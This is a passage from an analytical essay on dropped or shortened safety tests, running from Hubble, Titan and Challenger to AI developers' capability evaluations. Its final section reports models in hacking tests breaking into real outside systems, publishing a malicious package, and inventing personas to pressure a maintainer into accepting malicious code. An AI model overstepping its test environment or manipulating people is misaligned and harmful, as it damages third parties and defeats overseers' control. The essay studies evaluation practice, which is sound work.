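Perkin-Elmer, which made the mirror, had polished it using a *null corrector*, a set of lenses or mirrors that makes a correctly shaped telescope mirror look like a simple sphere, so that opticians can see where to polish. If the null corrector is wrong, they will polish the mirror accurately into the wrong shape. According to NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), one lens in Perkin-Elmer's device was 1.3 millimetres out of place, about 130 times the permitted error. Staff had set its position with a measuring rod and a beam of light, but the light had reflected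 off a cap on the rod where the coating had broken away. They then had to add spacers to move the lens to what looked like the right position, which should have made somebody suspicious.

NASA had accepted a plan with no full-accuracy test of the complete Hubble Space Telescope. Such a test could have required two extra mirrors at least as large as the main one, and would have cost about as much as the telescope's whole optical assembly. Dropping it was defensible, but rejecting cheaper tests as well was a mistake. The mirror's error was ten times the permitted amount, and a fairly crude test would have found it. People at the time believed that a test of the assembled telescope would be meaningful only if it was as accurate as the tests of the individual mirrors, but that is true only if the aim is to confirm the final polishing. Late in the project, an advisory group warned about this kind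 of large mirror error and suggested simple tests for it, but managers did not seriously consider the suggestion.

Perkin-Elmer already had the results it needed to find the error. A second null corrector, made only of lenses, showed it when staff used the device for another measurement of the finished mirror. So did a third device, which imitated a perfect mirror and helped staff align the equipment. Staff blamed both results on the devices that produced them, because they considered the main null corrector, which they called "certified", more precise. The investigating board found no record that anyone had certified it.

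The main device was designed to be the most precise of the three, but the other two were accurate enough to detect an error this large. The mirror was wrong by 0.4 of a wavelength of light, while the second device was accurate to 0.02 and the third to 0.14. Perkin-Elmer seems to have asked which device was best, when it needed to ask whether the disagreement was too large for the other two to have caused.

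Several people could have noticed the flaw. Some of the staff who did the measurements were deeply worried, but their concerns went no further than the head of their division. The company's designers, who understood the instruments, did not see the data. NASA had also paid Eastman Kodak to make a spare mirror by different methods, and either company's equipment could have been used to check the other's work. The programme was over budget, behind schedule and at risk of cancellation, so managers had many other problems to deal with. The board admitted that its judgements benefited from hindsight. Astronauts fitted corrective optics in December 1993, and the telescope has worked well since.

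### Titan's hull

Titan was a submersible that carried paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. Deep-diving craft usually have hulls of steel or titanium, but Titan's owner, OceanGate, built most of the hull from carbon fibre. Titan imploded during a dive in June 2023, killing all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, who founded and ran the company.

No outside body had certified the hull of OceanGate's submersible Titan, according to PortNews's account of the Coast Guard's findings. OceanGate had done some testing, including tests of one-third-scale models (U.S. Coast Guard, 2025). But the National Transportation Safety Board found that OceanGate had not tested Titan adequately and did not know how durable it was, according to 6abc's *NTSB's final report on implosion of Titan submersible headed to Titanic wreckage*.

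The difficult question was how many dives the hull would last. One successful deep dive shows only that the hull was strong enough for that dive, because the layers of carbon fibre can separate a little more each time. To find out how many dives it could survive, OceanGate could have put a full-size hull through repeated dives in a pressure chamber until it failed. NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) gives a value of about $4.2m for the submersible and its launch equipment, so destroying one hull would presumably have cost less than that. This is a lot for a small company, though not compared with what was at stake.

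Inspecting the hull was a cheaper option. In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, asked for a scan of Titan's first hull to look for hidden flaws. By his account in a later lawsuit, the company replied that no equipment could do this and that it would rely on microphones to detect cracking fibres. He objected that such a warning might come only moments before an implosion. OceanGate fired him. The company later found a crack in that hull and replaced it, and the replacement imploded.

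The microphones gave a warning much earlier than Lochridge had feared. *NTSB Report on the Titan Loss* (Ladkin, 2025) reports very loud noises at the end of dive 80, a clear sign that layers were separating. Titan was lost on dive 88. The NTSB found that OceanGate had misinterpreted its own data. According to HeraldNet's *NTSB*, the company also failed to investigate damage from earlier dives. It then stored Titan between seasons in conditions that probably weakened the hull further. The Coast Guard could not say for certain where the hull gave way, but gCaptain reports that the likely places were a glued joint at the front and the carbon fibre near it.

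Rush seems to have believed that the hull was sound. He was aboard himself, so the brake company's bad incentive does not explain his choices. Making a decision-maker share the danger is still a good idea, but it won't help much if that person underestimates it.

### Normalisation of deviance

The best-known explanation of how people come to believe such things is in Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Vaughan, a sociologist, examined why NASA launched the Space Shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 after engineers had warned that the cold might be dangerous. The Shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing seven people.

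The fault was in a joint between two sections of a solid-fuel booster. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, were supposed to seal the joint, and under the original design hot gas should never have damaged them. But after the second Shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They studied the damage, concluded that a ring could lose more rubber than that and still seal, and classed the erosion as an acceptable risk. When they found more damage after later flights, they repeated the analysis and accepted that damage too.

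Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. People accept a small departure from what they expected, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard for judging the next one. She first suspected that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. After studying NASA's internal records and interviews from the official investigations, and conducting interviews of her own, she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules. Each stage had analyses, reviews and signatures. The deviance was obvious only to outsiders who saw the whole sequence at once.

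Her account explains why the engineers themselves had approved the joint for years, which recklessness among managers cannot explain. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that it put too much weight on culture and too little on power. On the night before the launch, the engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against it, and managers with more authority got the advice reversed. Vaughan and Perrow can both be right, because gradual acceptance explains the years from 1981 to 1985 well, but by the last night some people had stopped accepting the risk and were overruled.

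The loss of the Shuttle Columbia in 2003 appeared to confirm Vaughan's theory. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on many flights, and NASA had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The accident board compared the loss with that of Challenger, but Vaughan helped to write that part of its report, so the comparison is not a fully independent test of her theory.

### Drift under cost pressure

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, proposed a more general mechanism in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's work as moving inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond one the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond another its staff have more work than they can manage, and beyond the third there is an accident. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff try to avoid overload by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures tend to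 move the work towards the third boundary.

People get daily feedback about costs and workload, but usually none about how close they are to an accident. Rasmussen thought that backup protections make this worse. If a system has several defences, someone can weaken one without any visible effect, and other people may meanwhile be weakening the rest. The checks at Macondo fit this pattern well. Rasmussen's evidence came from disasters such as the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge in 1987, where many people had made locally sensible decisions without knowing about each other's.

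In *Zero margin*, Scott, a former flight test engineer, describes much the same process. A test programme starts with large safety margins. After many flights without trouble, people assume that safe flying is routine, and they start to take shortcuts when money and time run short. In April 1980 Scott was aboard a business jet, also called the Challenger, when a combination of deferred engine maintenance, shortcuts and badly designed test equipment caused it to crash. He and the co-pilot parachuted out at low altitude and survived. The pilot, who had been warning managers about the aircraft for weeks, died because he got out too late to open his parachute.

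Rasmussen's theory is persuasive but hard to test. Nobody can measure the distance to the third boundary in advance, so after any accident an investigator can say that the organisation had drifted across it. The theory also seems to predict more accidents than there are, since almost every organisation is under pressure to save money. In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied how US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant kept very good safety records in demanding conditions. Staff there looked for small errors, and junior people could stop an operation, so organisations can resist drift. But the researchers had deliberately chosen successful organisations, so they could not show how many others had the same habits and failed anyway.

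### Why every test needs a judgement

Some sociologists think the difference between tested and untested questions is less clear than it has seemed so far. Trevor Pinch argued in *Testing – One, Two, Three … Testing!* (1993) that people can apply a test result to real use only if they judge that the test resembles real use in every way that matters. The test itself cannot establish this resemblance. Hubble's mirror, for example, passed its main test with an excellent score despite having the wrong shape.

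Donald MacKenzie found a real dispute of this kind when he interviewed the designers of American nuclear missiles for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The Air Force tested its missiles by firing them from California to an atoll in the Pacific, but in a war they would have flown over the Arctic. Critics, some of whom preferred bombers, doubted that the missiles would be as accurate on a route where the Earth's gravity was different. Defenders replied that they could calculate the difference. Nobody could settle the matter by testing, because a missile fired over the Arctic toward the Soviet Union could have been mistaken for an attack.

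MacKenzie also noticed that the people most certain of the test results were those who used them but had not produced them. The people who produced the results knew their weaknesses, and outsiders who opposed the programme doubted them too. The NASA interviews by Britton and Schaible fit this pattern, with managers more confident about testing than engineers were.

In *When the Chick Hits the Fan* (2007), John Downer studied the tests in which manufacturers fire dead birds into a running jet engine. Experts disagree about how heavy the birds should be, how many to fire at once and how fast. Each choice makes the test more like some real bird strikes and less like others. In later work Downer argued that airliners are safe mainly because of decades of flying similar designs and correcting what went wrong, rather than because of the tests. If he is right, builders of a radically new system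 should expect less protection from testing than aircraft makers seem to get, and they have no service record to make up for it.

An obvious weakness of this research is that, if every test depends on judgement, someone could conclude that dropping a test is no great loss, or that any critic can reject any result. The political theorist Langdon Winner complained in 1993 that Pinch's wider school of sociology had little to say about whether one technical choice was better than another. But people can often check a judgement that one thing resembles another. The drug regulators did so when they compared predictions with results in rats, and a second null corrector would have exposed the error in Hubble's mirror if anyone had believed it. Pinch's point is therefore most useful as a reason to ask for a list of differences from real use for full tests as well as for analyses that replace them.

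### The dropped tests that did no harm

The most serious objection to all of these theories is that they rest mainly on evidence from disasters. Investigators do not usually write long reports about skipped tests that had no consequences. If thousands of organisations skip tests as BP's engineers did, and nearly all of them avoid an accident, the inquiries will make skipping a test look much more dangerous than it is.

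Suppose there are 1,000 decisions to drop a test, and ten of them end in an accident. Investigators find cost pressure in nine of the ten. To tell whether cost pressure made an accident more likely, they would need to know how common it was in the other 990 decisions, which nobody has investigated.

| | Cost pressure in 20% of the harmless decisions | Cost pressure in 80% of the harmless decisions |
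|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident with cost pressure | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| Chance of an accident without it | 0.13% | 0.5% |

The inquiries would read the same in both scenarios, but cost pressure is a strong warning only in the first column, where it goes with a risk more than 30 times as high. In the second, the risk is only about twice as high, and investigating every decision made under cost pressure would turn up almost nothing wrong.

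Challenger is a real example of how much the missing cases can matter. The night before the launch, people discussed whether cold had contributed to O-ring damage on earlier flights. They looked only at the flights with damage, which included both cold and warm days, so the connection seemed weak. When the presidential commission later added the flights without damage, the connection became clear. Three of the 20 launches at 66°F or warmer had damaged rings, compared with all four launches at 63°F or colder.

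A fair study of dropped tests would need a complete list of such decisions in some industry, and researchers would have to draw it up before they knew the outcomes. It would need a comparison group of similar systems that were tested, since those sometimes fail too. Someone who did not know the outcomes would have to record the features of each decision, such as who made it and what evidence replaced the test. The study would also have to count the harm and expense that the tests themselves caused. It would have to run for a long time, because many faults appear only after years of use.

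No published study seems to meet all of these conditions. The drug trial comes closest, since companies made 45 predictions in advance and then ran every rat study anyway. But it measured how often a substitute gives the wrong answer, not how often an organisation wrongly decides to use one. The auditors of aircraft evacuations had a good list of tests and analyses, but too few accidents to compare the two.

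Bud's Offshore Energy (2010), a blog about the industry, quotes a questioner at a hearing on the disaster, who said that Schlumberger had sent crews to rigs for cement logs 74 times in the past year and that operators had sent them away unused only three times. BP was responsible for two of the three. These figures are probably consistent with the chief counsel's view that most operators would not have run a log at that stage, even though they make BP's decision look very unusual. Operators mostly call out a crew once they have already decided to run the log, so the 74 cases leave out all the wells where nobody called. BP was unusual because it had paid to have the crew standing by and then declined the information. Three cases are far too few to show how often that ends badly.

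The inquiries are still useful despite this objection. They can show, step by step, how people missed a fault, and engineers can look for the same steps elsewhere without knowing how common they are. Some errors are also clear from the reasoning alone. Treating full returns as proof that cement had sealed the well was a mistake, and would have been even if the well had held.

### Warning signs

The cases suggest several signs that a decision to drop a test is worth reviewing. Nobody has measured how often the same signs accompany sound decisions, so their presence doesn't show that a decision was wrong.

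The most serious mistake is requiring critics to prove that something is dangerous. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joint was at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers disputed their data. The engineer Roger Boisjoly later testified that they had been expected to prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe, when they normally had to prove that it was safe. They could not do so because nobody had ever tried the joint in such cold, so the lack of a test counted against the engineers who had noticed it. An organisation can guard against this by agreeing in advance that whoever wants to go beyond what has been demonstrated must show that it is safe.

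Another warning sign is that whoever controls the budget decides whether to drop the test. Perkin-Elmer's quality inspectors reported to the manager of the telescope project. The company's engineering managers kept them out of important areas at critical times, and the NASA office responsible for cost and schedule agreed to this. There is no written evidence that the inspectors protested. In a company as small as OceanGate, it may be unavoidable that one person controls both the money and the engineering. The only realistic check is then an outside certifier, and OceanGate did not use one.

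People may also change the pass criterion after seeing a result. On one Shuttle flight, gas eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius. Since a ring in a test had failed only when it was cut through a whole radius, officials said there was a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission, replied that the designers had not expected the rings to erode at all, so any erosion meant that something was wrong and there was no safety factor. NASA had quietly replaced the requirement "no erosion" with "not too much erosion" and measured the margin from the new requirement. People sometimes have good reasons to relax a criterion, but it helps to ask whether they would have accepted the new one before they saw the result.

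A temporary waiver can become permanent if people renew it without a review. In July 1985, after an especially bad case of erosion, NASA's booster manager placed a formal constraint on further launches until the problem was dealt with. He then waived it for each of the next six flights. The commission found that the top officials responsible for the launch decision had not known about the constraint or the waivers. Each renewal should have required new evidence and the approval of someone who had not signed the last one. An expiry date alone would not have been enough, because each waiver in effect lasted for only one flight.

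Both Perkin-Elmer and BP also explained away an unwelcome measurement by blaming the instrument. Instruments do fail, and engineers can't halt work for every odd reading, but they can test whether the instrument is faulty, often within an hour. If nobody does, they have probably accepted the explanation because it is convenient.

Finally, people may count past success as a test. According to Scott, those who wanted to launch Challenger could point to 24 successful missions. Even if those missions had all been alike, the rule of three would still have allowed a failure rate of about 12%. They had also all flown in warmer weather, so they were no evidence about a launch in the cold. Titan's record was misleading, because each dive could damage the hull. Its owner could have counted every safe return as another reason for confidence while the margin for the next dive shrank. The Shuttle abort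 that no crew ever needed had no past successes to count.

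## AI safety evaluations that are skipped, shortened or replaced by a precaution

Before Challenger's last launch, NASA's managers expected worried engineers to prove that the cold was dangerous. Some AI developers have done the opposite with a few models, adding safeguards because tests could not show that the models were safe without them. But models are becoming too capable for many of the tests to be useful, and the most realistic tests take longer than a developer usually allows before a release.

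### How developers look for dangerous capabilities

An *AI evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, used to inform decisions about training, release or safeguards. Before a release, developers worry especially that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into computers. A public model would refuse many requests for this kind of help, so testers often use a "helpful-only" version trained to comply. They give it tools such as a web browser, let it try each task several times, and compare its scores with human experts' scores or a fixed threshold.

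Developers have three main methods for evaluating a model's safety. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a computer can mark. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. A human trial compares people who can use the model with people who cannot.

In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, one of the organisers of a large biology trial compared its cost with that of two benchmarks. For red-teaming, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the hours but not the price. (A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. ChatGPT agent is a product that browses the web and runs programs for its user.)

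| Method | Example | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | Two sets of biology questions | About $0.4m and $2.9m to create | Testers can rerun it on each new model |
| Expert red-teaming | Seven biosecurity experts trying ChatGPT agent | Not published | Three to five hours each |
| Human trial | 153 novices in a laboratory | $1.9m | Eight weeks in the laboratory, and over a year's work for a team of four |

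The seven experts spent at most 35 hours in total, which would cost less than $20,000 even at $500 an hour. The trial cost about 100 times as much, which is still no more than a good benchmark costs. The organiser thought the main obstacle to running more trials was a shortage of people who could manage them.

Trials can also take too long to affect the decision to release a model. Companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. A trial that ends after the release can still lead a company to tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers. The organiser therefore proposed a trial about every six months, with benchmarks for each model in between. This plan would not work if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), because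 nobody can recall them.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

*Precautionary classification* means treating a model as having a dangerous capability because tests have not ruled it out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in May 2025. Its policy defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter protections than the one below. A model needs ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

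Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 crossed this threshold. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some relevant tests, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic added that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach the threshold.

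After launching its previous model, Anthropic had already decided to protect its next, most advanced one at the higher level, even if it had not yet shown that this was necessary. The decision was therefore not a last-minute way around a late test. Anthropic wanted to have the safeguards ready in time and to practice running them. They included programs that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block help with biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls to make the model's weights harder to steal.

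Under Anthropic's policy, the higher level of protection applied unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. Leaving a test unfinished therefore made the higher level more likely to apply.

### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. It reasoned that recent improvements might each look minor but together take a model over the threshold. This reasoning is a good defence against the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept small departures from a safety standard.

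The evidence was mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depended mainly on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four, whereas OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. But it failed 15 hard virology questions that o3 also usually failed. The seven experts thought the agent could save trained researchers days of work, but that its mistakes could set a partly experienced user back by months. The agent also seemed to change during SecureBio's tests. It began answering after one short step of reasoning, and its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's.

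OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating in August 2025, again without definitive evidence, and kept it for later models in the series.

In February 2026, OpenAI extended the approach to hacking. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), past severe attacks required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI had a benchmark for each skill and considered good results on all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the benchmarks were easier than attacking a well-defended network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could not rule out that it was High.

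GPT-5.3-Codex improved little on the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, in two of the evaluations. The two models were level on professional hacking challenges, and on the consistency benchmark the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the gap was about three attempts out of 102 and could easily have been chance. These small differences don't make the rating wrong. Chance will put some models on the wrong side of any threshold, and it is usually better to put safeguards on a harmless model than to leave a dangerous one without them.

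OpenAI was less careful in announcing the rating. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), which on its own suggests that OpenAI had settled the question. The company's post said that it lacked definitive evidence.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of a developer taking a precaution while a safety question was open and later getting an answer. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for the model. A model is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring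 all its internal agentic uses, in which the model acts on its own. It would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI continued testing and concluded 25 days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released it on 3 September with limits on its most advanced hacking abilities. The August classification deferred the question more than it closed it, because OpenAI added protection at once and still finished the test.

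### What a precaution leaves open

Precautionary classification follows the same reasoning as redesigning the train brake without a test when a defect is already likely enough. If a model is fairly likely to be dangerous, and the burden of safeguards is small compared with the possible harm, a developer should add them whatever an evaluation would show. The developer can therefore add them without waiting for the result, though it still won't know whether the model is dangerous.

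The argument for taking a precaution instead of testing gets weaker as the precaution becomes more burdensome. Anthropic's classifiers needed only a moderate amount of extra computing power, though they would also block some legitimate requests. Astra's classification delayed parts of its development and release. A burdensome precaution gives a company more reason to find out whether the model is harmless, but also more reason to hope that it is.

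The brake redesign was also certain to remove any defect, whereas AI safeguards can fail. Before the classification, the safety claim depends on the model being too weak to help an attacker. Afterwards it depends on the safeguards, so they need the most thorough tests. Anthropic expected the first version of its safeguards to be imperfect, and testers had already found a few potentially effective *jailbreaks*, ways of wording a request to get past the protections. Anthropic said it had identified remedies for these.

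In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Real attempts are not independent, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. The attacker would also have to get past separate classifiers and monitoring, but a refusal rate alone cannot show that the whole system is safe.

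The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, made a similar distinction about ChatGPT agent. Its *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence, but left open whether the company's framework could prevent misuse while still allowing beneficial uses.

A precautionary rating also doesn't show that a model is below the next threshold. Anthropic had to determine separately that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. At OpenAI, only six months passed between the first precautionary High rating for hacking and the announcement that Astra might be Critical. A company could miss the next threshold if it applied the High safeguards and then stopped testing capabilities because it thought more tests would change nothing.

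A precaution can outlast the reason for it. Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Claude Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold, but its announcement gave no date. Keeping unnecessary safeguards is much less dangerous than omitting necessary ones, but they may block legitimate requests from biologists. A review date would make somebody check whether that is still justified.

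### Tests that models have outgrown

A benchmark can help rule out a danger only while models do badly on it. If a model can't answer questions that a weapon-maker would need to answer, even after testers have tried hard to bring out its abilities, it probably can't help much. But a high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because real work is harder than answering questions. These benchmarks therefore become less informative as models improve. In early 2025, for example, o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR's post.

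OpenAI has openly dropped or replaced several tests:

| Test | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Standard set of harmful requests | Planned in July 2025 to stop publishing the results | Models scored almost perfectly |
| School- and college-level hacking challenges | Had stopped reporting them by February 2026 | Models had become more capable, and it had better benchmarks |
| Six of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, the benchmark for consistency | Did not run them on GPT-5.3-Codex | Technical trouble in adapting the benchmark |
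| ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks | Added a new version for Astra with 20 more recent flaws | Astra scored 100% and might have seen the answers in training |

Dropping the standard test set was sensible because it could no longer detect failures that a harder set revealed. ChatGPT agent had a perfect score in six of the standard set's eight categories. On the harder set, based on conversations like those of real users, it gave an acceptable answer in only about 80% of the harassment cases and 83% of those about non-violent wrongdoing. The standard set would still be worth running privately, because later training may make a model worse at something it used to do well, and an automated test takes little effort to repeat.

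The missing CVE-Bench tasks did not matter much either. If GPT-5.3-Codex had failed all six, its score would have fallen from 90% to about 77%, and OpenAI might have rated it below High. The company applied the safeguards anyway, so leaving out the tasks could not have made the decision less cautious. The same omission would be more serious if a developer had declared its model safe.

OpenAI handled an earlier replacement well. In 2025 it introduced harder hacking challenges, on which models scored roughly 30% to 50% lower. It therefore also ran two older models on the new challenges, so readers could compare their scores with ChatGPT agent's.

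METR estimates an AI model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take 16 hours or longer, and METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable. If a model tried each of the five once and solved them all, that result would show, with 95% confidence, only that its success rate on such tasks is above about 55%. A model with a true success rate of 50% would solve at least four of the five about 19% of the time. Adding long tasks would help, but they are expensive to prepare because a skilled person may need days to do each one.

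When benchmarks no longer distinguish between models, developers rely more on expert judgement. Expert judgement can be very strong evidence that a model is dangerous. For example, once Astra had broken into a hardened browser, evaluators didn't need a large sample to know that it could. Expert judgement is weaker evidence that a model is safe, because experts who find nothing in a few hours may have missed something.

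Some developers also survey their own staff about a model's abilities. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic said that most of its automated tests of AI research ability had become too easy for the model. It surveyed 16 employees, and none thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Employees know the model well and see it do real work, which no benchmark reproduces. But colleagues at one company may overlook the same things, and they have a stake in the answer.

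### The biology trial

Researchers have checked expert judgement against one large human trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety classifiers, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the novices attempted tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were not taught the methods and had to choose their own materials. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

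Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), though this narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further on average, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

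AI may have made a difference that the trial missed. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A modest benefit is the most likely explanation, and a very large one is unlikely.

Specialists and people with a good forecasting record had expected many more participants to finish, predicting 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group. Their figure for the AI group was about five times too high. They erred on the side of caution, but the mistake is a reason to be careful about replacing tests with surveys. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the results and saw each other's forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research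 Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

The models in the trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had put under ASL-3 a month before the trial began. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the model was below the threshold, because participants could choose among many models and only one kind of biological work was covered. The results came out nine months after Anthropic's decision. To wait for them, the company would have had to delay the model or release it with weaker protection, so the precaution was reasonable even if the model was harmless.

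The result is much weaker evidence about later models because, like an evacuation test from 1974, it describes systems and users that have since changed. Hong and colleagues warned against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model, and people may since have learned to use these tools better. The trial also left out experienced biologists, who are better at recognising wrong answers.

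The figure for the internet group should stay useful longer, because it doesn't depend on how good the models are. It can also help researchers choose the size of the next trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%, they would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as in 2025. They could use fewer if they measured progress through the steps instead of counting only the people who finished.

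As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Developers therefore have no direct evidence that current models give novices as little practical help as mid-2025 models did. Until they have that evidence, the old trial is not a good reason to remove a precaution.

### Shortened testing and late system cards

Outsiders can dispute a precautionary rating because it is public, but it is harder for them to tell whether a developer has rushed its tests. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside groups had only days to evaluate its latest models, down from months, and that some testers had less than a week for o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testing had revealed some dangerous capabilities only after two months.

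OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Both sides therefore agreed that testing took less time, but it remains an allegation that the tests got worse. Automation can shorten a benchmark from weeks to hours without making it less informative, but it saves much less time for an expert who has to learn what a new model can do. The newspaper's sources were mostly anonymous and OpenAI did not publish a full timetable, so outsiders could not confirm or refute the allegation.

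The same report included a complaint that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. This argument from similarity, which aircraft manufacturers also use, would be more convincing if OpenAI listed the differences and repeated a few tests on the released version.

Late system cards are easier to document because anyone can compare the release and publication dates. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August.

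None of this proves that the companies skipped the tests, and Google said it had tested its model for safety before the release. But outsiders could not check the results while the public was already using the model. Calling a release experimental is a weak excuse, since the label does not make a widely available model any less dangerous. OpenAI's reason is better, because a model weaker than one the company has already tested may add little risk. The company could still publish a page comparing the two models and listing any new abilities.

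OpenAI was more open with Astra. It published its *Safety overview* (2026) on release day, and the system card has a dated list of later changes. On 22 September, for instance, OpenAI (2026) noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. Such a list takes little work and lets readers see when a developer has replaced a test.

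## AI safety tests halted because running them did harm

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models also hacked four services that OpenAI did not name, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). By the end of the month, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had found that models in their own tests had also acted against outsiders. All three organisations halted some of their testing.

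### What happened in the tests

These tests measured hacking ability. In a typical test, the model tries to break into a fictional company and find a piece of hidden information. Testers switch off some of the model's safeguards, so the test environment has to protect computers outside the test.

Anthropic began checking its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. One model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data, and another published a malicious software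 package that ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, a small risk for a single run, but developers run such tests many thousands of times. Anthropic's first search missed an attack on outsiders by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic found it about seven months later, while gathering records for an outside review by METR. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

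AISI's tests went wrong between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, AISI found a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test. In the most serious case, an agent (a model acting on its own) invented several people to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

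AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the models could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". AISI seems to have set no condition for reopening the decision to test this way, and that decision needed one as much as a decision to drop a test does.

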